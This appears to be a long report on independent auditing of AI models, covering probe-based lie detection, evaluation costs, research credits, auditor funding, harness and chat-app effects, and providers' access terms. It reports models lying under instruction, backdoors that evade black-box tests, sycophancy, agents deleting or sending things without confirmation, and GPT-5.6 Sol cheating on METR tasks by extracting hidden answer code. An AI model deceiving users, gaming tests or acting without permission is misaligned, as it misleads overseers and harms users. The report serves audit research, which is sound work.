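An auditor that saw only the model's yes or no answer scored about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries per model and a probe of 100,000 parameters. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost. With all of this access, the average was about 0.69, still far from reliable, though it includes auditors with very few queries. More queries helped once the auditor could see inside the model, but only up to about 100 per model.

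The benefit of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side test, the developer simply used the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model was unsure about most of these inputs, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

#### Lies

The third task used real language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the number is the model's size in billions of parameters). Each had answered simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie.

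The auditor had between 100 and 3,000 transcripts already marked as honest or false, and a probe with roughly 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. The table gives the largest probe's scores, averaged over the four models, on the same scale as before.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
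| Also the hidden state nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden states | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain from access came from reading the model's internals at a single point near the output, and reading five more points added very little. Transcripts helped auditors without internal access about three times as much as those with it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average score by at most 0.035.

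### The exchange rate between access and data

Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources, such as access and queries, as an exchange rate. To find it, they draw curves through all the combinations of resources that give the same score. More queries can replace lost access if they keep the auditor on the same curve, but not if the score falls however many the auditor gains.

For lie detection, the amount of extra data needed to make up for not seeing a hidden state varied widely between models. On Mistral, an auditor with token probabilities and 1,000 transcripts scored 0.856, slightly more than one with a hidden state and 100 transcripts (0.849), so ten times the data was enough. On Gemma, it took about thirty times the data. On Llama, 3,000 transcripts were not quite enough, and on Qwen they fell well short (0.884 against 0.983 with a hidden state). A rule that set the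 same minimum access for every model would therefore require too much for some and too little for others.

These scores also apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three new kinds: denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose, picking a wrong answer for such a user, and claiming a character opposite to the model's usual one. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

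On Llama's wrong answers to harmful questions, the auditor scored 0.57 with token probabilities but only 0.49, no better than guessing, with every hidden state. Extra transcripts often lowered scores too. The probe had probably learned the signs of a model that someone had told to lie, which may differ from the signs of lying in general. More access helped in other cases. For example, it raised the score on Qwen's false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87.

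These failures suggest that white-box audits in general might miss a kind of deceit that nobody thought to train the auditor's method on, even if a provider granted everything Apollo asks for. They also suggest some caution about Anthropic's figures for unspoken evaluation awareness, which depend partly on probes trained on contrasting examples.

The lie detection task is closer to practice than the two tasks that use small classifiers, but it covers only four older models, one main kind of lie, and replies from a benchmark. Other auditing methods might do better than these probes with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve.

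A more awkward limitation is that measuring an exchange rate requires every level of access. Goyal and colleagues could do it because they had trained the classifiers themselves and could download the language models. Nobody outside Anthropic can find out how many extra queries would make up for not seeing Claude's hidden layers. An auditor negotiating for extra queries in place of that access would have to accept the provider's estimate or use one from an open model, and the gap between Mistral and Qwen shows how far off an open model's estimate could be.

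Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which is very hard for auditors to detect by black-box testing even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues cite similar evidence from an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. But Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period.

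The disagreement mostly disappears once the audit has a specific question. A provider that won't reveal a model's internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor a higher rate limit or pay for more queries instead, but this would be useless to an auditor who suspected the provider of replacing the model's answers.

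## What testing costs at the provider's prices, and who pays

An auditor who makes up for limited access with more queries still has to buy them. For one model, the bill for a round of tests is

tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading,

where the token counts are averages for one attempt at one task. Grading means deciding whether each attempt succeeded, which may take a simple program, another model or a person.

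Auditors need to run each test more than once because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, compared pairs of runs by the same open models under conditions that turned out to make no difference. Depending on the model, between 22 and 147 of the 800 results changed between pass and fail.

### One test at two prices

Kovalenko and Redchych, who work at the Czech Technical University in Prague, also published the token counts needed to apply the formula. In their test, a model acts as an assistant with access to simulated services, such as a file system and a travel agency. A program then checks whether the model deleted, sent or paid for anything the user hadn't asked it to.

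One run of 800 conversations with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, used 107 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens, or about 134,000 and 2,000 per conversation. The input is so large because each conversation takes about 11 requests, and the harness resends everything so far with each one.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives a price of 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so a conversation costs about 1.4 cents. The same tokens cost $1.15 at Fable 5.2's list price. The table shows the cost of running all 800 conversations once. Grading costs nothing here because a program does it.

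| | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounts | $11.50 | $920 |
| Batch discount only | $5.75 | $460 |
| Caching only | $2.73 | $159 |
| Both | $1.37 | $79 |

Caching saves so much because 93% of the input repeated earlier text. Kovalenko and Redchych kept caching on and paid $2.75 for Haiku. They estimated $193 for Fable 5.1, whose prices were a quarter higher than Fable 5.2's. The Fable figures are based on Haiku's token count, and a model that reasons at greater length would cost more.

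The batch discount halves the price of requests that can wait. It suits tests made up of separate questions, which an auditor can send all at once. In a conversation, each step depends on the last reply, so each batch could include only one step from each of the 800 conversations, and the cached text might expire between batches. The bottom row is therefore a best case for tests of agents.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached tokens, so the same test with caching would cost about $273. OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, has the same list price as Haiku 5.5.

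An auditor needs 30,000 conversations to look for a one-in-10,000 behavior. If they were as long as these, they would cost about $6,000 on Fable 5.2 with caching, or about $100 on Haiku.

Grading can cost more than the tokens. A person reading all 800 conversations at five minutes each would need 67 hours. At $50 an hour, that comes to more than $3,300, about 20 times the cost of running Fable 5.2 with caching.

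### Why agents are expensive to test

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, collects the costs of larger tests. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 an attempt, or about $490 for each model on each benchmark.

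Costs vary widely around the averages. A run of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Some of the difference comes from the harness, and much of it from the model's price. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Fable 5.2 costs just over half as much per token as Opus 4.1 did, so old totals for the most expensive models are higher than the same tokens would cost now.

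The $40,000 paid for a single attempt at each task. Eight attempts at each would have cost about $320,000, but they can change the result considerably. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, success can fall from 60% in a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight. If every task were equally hard and failures were random, the second figure would be under 2%. So the agent must be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which a single attempt at each can't show.

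PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running it with OpenAI's older model o1 cost about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with a smaller model added $1,320, and renting graphics chips (GPUs) for the experiments brought the total to roughly $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent.

Comparing six models three times each takes 18 such evaluations, which would cost $171,000 if every model were as expensive as o1. The Hugging Face article gives a more cautious figure of over $150,000. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that skips running the code and costs less than half as much, because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

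Part of the money spent on these tests does not go to the provider. MLE-Bench, in which agents compete in 75 data-science contests, cost about $5,500 per run, of which $2,700 paid for 1,800 hours of GPU time. If OpenAI had given its tokens away, an auditor would still have paid about half. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, also required 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours, to compare models with people.

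The Hugging Face article argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. The prices make this believable for academics and journalists, but they don't show whether auditors actually run out of money first. The claim fits government institutes less well, since the article also reports that the UK AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps.

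### Falling prices and cheaper tests

The cost of running a given test falls quickly. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a $9,500 evaluation would cost about $1,060 a year later.

Waiting for prices to fall doesn't help an auditor judging a new model, because the model's risks begin when people start using it. Reasoning models also do better with more computing power, so finding out what a new one can do means paying for long attempts at the highest current prices. Cottier thought thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. He also pointed out that a dangerous ability that is expensive to find today may soon be cheap for anyone to use, which is a reason to pay for the test early.

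Auditors can save money by running fewer tasks. Researchers have cut some sets of simple questions to a hundredth of their size or less and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best method so far keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. These methods are designed to preserve a ranking, but a safety auditor may be looking for the one conversation in thousands where a model does something dangerous, and dropping tasks makes that conversation easier to miss.

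Sharing test results can also save money. According to the Hugging Face article, providers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for the same tests because earlier teams published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition runs a public store for full test records in a common format. Auditors can use it to reuse other outsiders' records, but if they reuse the provider's own records, they have to trust the company under audit to have published all of them.

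### What a $100 budget leaves out

Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 to spend on API models. They estimated that running all three versions of their test would cost $580 on Fable 5.1, $262 on Opus 5.5 and about $1,010 on four Claude models together. The $100 covered Haiku 5.5 in full and Sonnet 5.5 in part, and they left Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 for future work. They could still test 11 open models because they ran those on a GPU instead of paying by the token.

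In 712 of the conversations, the task required an action that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Haiku completed the task and got the user's confirmation for every such action in only six of them. It is still unknown whether Fable 5.1 asks permission more often, although people are more likely to trust the stronger model with important work. Kovalenko and Redchych could afford to use Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to help decide which actions counted as destructive, but they could not afford to test them.

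The missing sum was about $900, which is trivial for a provider or a well-funded institute. At Fable 5.2's prices, the $580 would already have fallen to $464. But even ordinary list prices can limit which models a small university group tests, and the group drops the most capable ones first.

Larger projects also leave out tests. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a set of safety tests for teams of agents that work together. It covers five kinds of setting, four kinds of attack, four defenses and four ways of connecting the agents, which makes up to 320 combinations for each model. The researchers tested only some of them because of the cost. A defense that worked well against a single compromised agent gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, so an untested combination can't be assumed safe.

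Researchers can sometimes cut the cost of testing without losing much accuracy. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use by asking them several questions about each transcript. They used at most five questions to save money, but lost little accuracy because it stopped improving at around five to seven.

### Customer discounts and research credits

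Auditors with an ordinary account can use caching and batch discounts. OpenAI also charges half price for its Flex service. Anthropic's hosted agent service has no batch mode, so an auditor who tests agents there pays at least the full token price, minus any savings from caching. Anthropic says in its price list that academic and research discounts "may be available", but gives no amounts.

Subscriptions are even cheaper for heavy use, but their terms make testing difficult. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms banned automated access without an API key unless the company had explicitly allowed it, and OpenAI's banned users from extracting output automatically. Anthropic does let subscribers use `claude -p`, its command for running tasks unattended, within their subscription limits, so they can script a modest number of tests, although the notice doesn't mention testing. The monthly API credit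 is simpler to use because it pays for ordinary API requests. The larger Max plan's $200 credit would cover one run of Kovalenko and Redchych's test on Fable 5.2.

Each of the three largest American providers also gives credits to researchers. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for work on responsible deployment, risks and effects on society, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The maximum would pay for three runs of the same test on GPT-6 Astra. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and the credits expire after a year.

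OpenAI reviews applications for credits every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue them. Someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months, and a newer model may have replaced the one they wanted to test by then. The credits cover only public models, and OpenAI's usage policies still apply. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account over a safety test, the researcher has to appeal like any other user.

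Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, and Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* directs alignment researchers to it. The credits work only with Anthropic's standard models, not unreleased or experimental ones, because the program is large.

Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers academics higher rate limits and credits, but doesn't state the amount. It lists evaluations and benchmarks first among the topics Google wants them to study. Only people at academic institutions or academic research organisations can apply, which appears to exclude independent auditors such as METR. Google can withdraw the credits at its discretion. Google Cloud separately offers up to $5,000 for academic research on its computers.

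Providers are more generous to researchers who use their models to do science. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free use of its best ChatGPT models through 2027. These programs show that the companies could afford to give auditors far more than $1,000. The difference doesn't prove hostility to testing, because science projects may need more computing power and they also make good publicity.

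Credits also can't be pooled. A thousand dollars from OpenAI buys nothing from Anthropic, so an auditor comparing three providers needs three successful applications.

### A high price for everyone or for auditors

A high list price makes testing harder but doesn't single out auditors. To do that, a provider would have to charge more for the same tokens when they are used for testing, or set a very high price on something only auditors want. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a surcharge for testing, and no auditor appears to have complained publicly of one. The published programs for researchers lower the price.

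A surcharge on auditors' tokens would be hard to enforce, because an auditor could open an ordinary account and look like any other customer. A provider could instead raise the price for everyone to deter a handful of testers, but it would lose business to its rivals.

Prices for special access are harder to check because the terms of pre-release tests are in private contracts. A provider could ask for a prohibitive fee without anyone else knowing, so the absence of such a fee from price lists is weak evidence that no provider asks for one.

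OpenAI charges more for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model it offers through a cybersecurity program called Daybreak. It costs $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who wants to measure how well OpenAI's models can hack might have to pay three to four times as much to test this one. Security companies pay the same price, so the premium isn't aimed at auditors.

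A provider can also stop selling a service. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down, although fine-tuning is part of the access Charnock and colleagues want for auditors. New auditors and customers can't buy it from OpenAI, however large their budget.

### What happened to researchers at Twitter

Twitter, now called X, is the best-known case of a company pricing out the people who studied it. From 2021 it let approved academics collect 10 million posts a month through its API for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. Musk said bots were abusing the free API.

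By the middle of that year, the platform charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. Getting 10 million required an enterprise contract, and Wired reported that these started at $42,000 a month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research then surveyed 167 researchers. Reuters reported that they had cancelled, paused or changed more than 100 studies of the platform, some of them because of both the price and the fear of being sued.

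X's new prices applied to everyone, but they affected academics most because academics needed large amounts of data and had no revenue to pay for it. Only X could sell them its posts, just as only Anthropic can grant access to Claude. The case shows that a company can shut out independent researchers by raising prices for everyone, whatever its motive.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of company earn money differently. X earned most of its revenue from advertising and could lose most of its API users without losing much revenue. The API is a main source of Anthropic's income, and a price too high for any university would also drive away the clinic-software firm. Auditors of public models have also usually paid from the start, and the price per token has been falling. Research credits are a closer parallel, because providers give them voluntarily and could end them as abruptly as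 Twitter ended its academic program.

### Who pays the auditors

Organizations that test frontier models get their money from several sources. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million it received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program run by TED. As of 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it used free access and computing credits the companies provided. Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, some from Open Philanthropy.

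An auditor funded by donations can still have ties to the industry through its donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. That tie is much weaker than a contract with Anthropic would be, since an investor's foundation is one step removed from the company and Apollo has published unflattering results about Claude models.

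Free credits create a more direct dependence. Suppose an auditor runs $100,000 of tests on one provider's models each year, and the provider covers $80,000 of that with credits. If the provider stopped, the auditor would have to find $80,000 elsewhere or give up four fifths of the tests. The auditor knows this when deciding how to word a report, so the provider doesn't need to make any threats. The credits would cost the provider only $20,000 if three quarters of the API price is profit, as SemiAnalysis assumed.

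An auditor who also sells other services to the provider has more to lose. Irregular, a security company that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and such companies hope to sell each client more than one test. The standard warning comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts.

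The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets limits on such ties. AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, or have other significant commercial business with them. The evaluators should also refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find. These rules are sensible, though some signatories run or work for evaluation groups that would benefit from them over companies that also sell other products or services.

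The letter permits a fixed fee, but a provider that disliked a report could still decline to hire the auditor again. The letter therefore also calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will be paid even after unflattering findings. It doesn't define how much business counts as significant, and it has no rule on free credits. By the reasoning above, $80,000 of credits a year should count as significant.

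### The case for making providers pay

Providers create the risks that auditors look for and earn the revenue, so it seems fair that they should pay for testing. They can also easily afford it. If thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, a 0.01% charge on the $37 billion business market that Menlo Ventures estimated for 2025 would raise $3.7 million. Donors may lose interest or prefer to fund work on certain risks, and governments can cut budgets, so without money from the industry, auditing may remain limited to the few groups that a handful of foundations like. Companies already pay for their own financial audits, which investors still find useful despite failures like Enron.

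The danger comes mostly from letting the company choose and pay its own auditor, and there is good evidence that changing this helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was higher.

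In the experiment, auditors for a randomly chosen group of plants were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements rechecked by other people. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

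Providers could pay into a similar pool for AI audits, with someone else choosing the auditors. The rechecking would be harder to copy, because a second team can retest an unreleased model only if the provider gives it access, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney again with separate equipment.

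## Testing a model through the provider's own tools

An auditor with access to a model and the money to test it still has to choose which software to run it in. The simplest choice is to send questions through the API or use an open-source harness, but most people use a model inside the provider's own product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, while much of the evidence about what such models can do comes from the API.

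The provider's harness might also reveal abilities that don't appear in another harness. Anthropic and OpenAI design Claude Code and Codex around their own models, and a provider can train a model on work done in the harness the model will later use. An auditor who ran that model in a harness it wasn't trained on could mistake trouble with the tools for a lack of ability.

Some safeguards are built into the product rather than the model. A chat app can add its own filters, search tools and system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), and an API request may include none of these. An auditor may therefore need to test the complementary features that help a provider keep its customers.

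### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also provided a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness. METR ran its main tests in its own harness, ReAct, where the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

The tests measured the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR gave these estimates in a post that OpenAI reviewed before publication:

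| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They all come from the same set of runs, so the gap between 11 and 270 hours reflects the scoring rule, not a change of harness.

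The harness may still have affected how often the model cheated. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can both influence cheating. But METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, and ReAct's prompts can't fully explain that if they stayed much the same across those tests. Repeating the tasks in Codex would have helped separate the model's tendencies from the harness's influence, but METR's post includes no such comparison.

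### Provider harnesses against open ones

METR (2026) had made that comparison with older models in February. It ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR then recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

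One likely reason is that people use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. The token limit doesn't seem to explain the result, because Claude Code did about the same when METR quadrupled its limit to 32 million.

METR acknowledged that its set-up for both products was still rough. It thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 did, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still matter to an auditor deciding whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability.

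Tests of somewhat newer models had similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each maker's own harness and in the open-source OpenCode. A model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the three models never changed. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its maker's harness than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode.

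However, a model's score can also vary greatly between open harnesses. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle constraints of different priority, gave GPT-5.4-Mini 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. The top model also changed with the harness. An auditor who had tried only Cline would have seriously underestimated GPT-5.4-Mini, but could have corrected the mistake without OpenAI's help.

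Providers sometimes get better results from their models than outsiders can. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, finds that providers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models exceed the best open-source results by 2% to 4%. It attributes the advantage to better prompts, selection among several attempts and more computing power. Auditors could copy these methods in an open harness if they knew the details and could afford the extra attempts.

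A provider's harness can even suit a model that the provider didn't make. *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about rules, found that three of four open Qwen models were most accurate on a set of numerical problems when run in Claude Code. A good result in Claude Code therefore doesn't prove that the model's maker trained it for that harness.

### Large differences in cost

The harness can affect an auditor's bill far more than it affects the score. Hugging Face reports that Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups and found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Hugging Face describes the harness as a major cause of this variation.

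*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) isolated the effect of the harness by running the same two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's share of tasks solved varied by no more than eight percentage points across harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

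The true difference in cost is probably smaller. OpenCode's total includes cached tokens, which many providers sell at a steep discount. Goose's total also looks too low, perhaps because it leaves out some tokens. With the Qwen model, it comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns. A harness that resends the conversation at every turn would normally use far more.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, either. Vats and Golev cite an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness, using 257 million input tokens, and 57.8% in another, using 3.9 million. An auditor on a fixed budget could repeat the test in the second harness many times for what one run in the first would cost.

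The provider's pricing can also influence which harness an auditor chooses. *InferenceBench* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex with account logins instead of API keys. Where a subscription's terms allow testing, its discount can attract auditors as well as customers to the provider's harness, though auditors can still pay list price to test the same public model in another harness.

### When the chat app and the API disagree

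Auditors can run coding harnesses automatically, but chat apps are harder to test. Wang and colleagues built a tool for testing them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the closest matching APIs, with web search and personalisation turned off where possible.

Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website. Some gaps were large enough to change an auditor's conclusion. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

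The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test gives the model two versions of a personal conflict, with the person in the wrong switched, and records whether the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API than in the chat app. An auditor who used only the API would have concluded that the chat app was much less sycophantic than it was.

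Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulating versions of the providers' system prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent between attempts as the website's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap either. Some of it may come from the models themselves, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that a website and an API use the same checkpoint.

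Auditors can't adjust API results by a fixed amount to match ChatGPT, because the difference between the two can reverse from one model version to the next. In *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Duke University put 50 patients' questions to two GPT models through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% for ChatGPT and 99% for the API. The medical content of the answers differed much less.

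The Duke test also left out users' chat history and medical records, which ChatGPT's health feature can use. Pu and colleagues point out that researchers can't reproduce such features through the API, and they want providers to offer a version of the API that reproduces them. Until then, auditors have to use ChatGPT itself to find out how it advises a patient whose records it can see.

Testing a chat app on a large scale is slow and may break the provider's terms. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, the 30,000 conversations needed to look for a one-in-10,000 behavior would take 25 days.

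The provider may also change the product before the test is over. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, during which Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Of Google's written answers, 56% mentioned a state's official election website, but none of the lists did.

### Testing chatbots on voting questions

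*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten US states. Of the answers to ordinary voters' questions in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter would need. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and was 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

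These figures may not match what voters see, because the researchers reached five of the six models through APIs. They cautioned that an API may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer product. They questioned Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta had no similar API, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

A provider can also add election features to its chat app that an API test would miss. In October 2026, Anthropic announced plans to add official voting information to the Claude chatbot, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). An API request might not include that information.

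A provider can respond to a poor score on almost any API test by arguing that some of its safeguards were inactive in the API. An auditor who intends to criticise a consumer product, such as a chat app, should therefore repeat at least a sample of the questions in that product. If its answers are about as bad as the API's, inactive safeguards can't explain most of the errors.

### Choosing a harness for the question

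An auditor making claims about what users experience has to test the provider's own product, and so depends on the provider to keep the account open and tolerate automated questions. This dependence is strongest for chat apps with private prompts and features that the API lacks, and weaker for coding agents, because ordinary customers can run Claude Code and Codex on their own computers.

An open harness can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model writes a working cyberattack in ReAct, it has that ability, whether or not it would have been faster in Codex. A failure in ReAct is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded in another harness. An auditor should therefore try both the provider's harness and a good open one before reporting that a model lacks an ability. Existing comparisons suggest that the provider's harness will seldom change the result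 much, but newer models may be more specialised for it.

An open harness is usually better for comparing models from several providers. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model with the same code and avoids product harnesses because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. *Scientist World* (2026) instead uses each provider's official harness where one exists, and acknowledges that it is comparing each model together with its harness. This may be more useful to a customer choosing between Claude Code and Codex, but it can't show which underlying model is better.

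An open harness also lets the auditor read and change the prompts. If METR wanted to know whether an instruction in ReAct encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, it could remove the instruction and rerun the tasks. With a closed product, the auditor would need the provider to make the change.

Whichever harness auditors use, they should publish its version and settings with the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release of a harness such as Claude Code could require another test, even if the model stayed the same.

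## Who decides on access, and on what terms

Anyone can start testing a released model by opening an account, but the provider can close that account. Deeper access requires a contract, and the provider chooses who gets one. Either way, the provider writes most of the terms, and these can determine what an auditor may try, which staff they may talk to, and how much of the results they may publish.

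### What an ordinary account allows

Public terms of service restrict auditors mainly through their rules about safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use banned customers from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it is supposed to refuse) without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Google banned attempts to get around its safety filters, but said it might make exceptions for purposes such as science and education.

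An auditor has to try to break safeguards to find out whether they work. Suppose an auditor sends 500 jailbreaks to a public chatbot, and 20 of them produce instructions for a weapon. This activity looks like a persistent attack in the provider's monitoring software, and the provider may suspend the account before the test is finished. An auditor who publishes the result also admits to breaking the provider's terms of service.

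In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two "safe harbours" for independent auditors. A company would promise not to sue anyone who did safety research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, and it would also protect their accounts from suspension. The promise not to sue is not much use alone, because an auditor without an account can't continue the test. OpenAI's research credits don't protect accounts in this way, since the holders must still follow its usage policies.

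All three companies also barred customers from using their models to develop competing ones. An independent auditor is unlikely to do that, but Anthropic relied on its terms when it cut off OpenAI in August 2025. It told Wired that OpenAI could still have API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard in the industry. So Anthropic was willing to let even a rival test Claude, but it kept the power to decide whether a comparison counted as benchmarking or product research.

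### A model that only selected organisations could use

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. An auditor outside the program could not have bought access.

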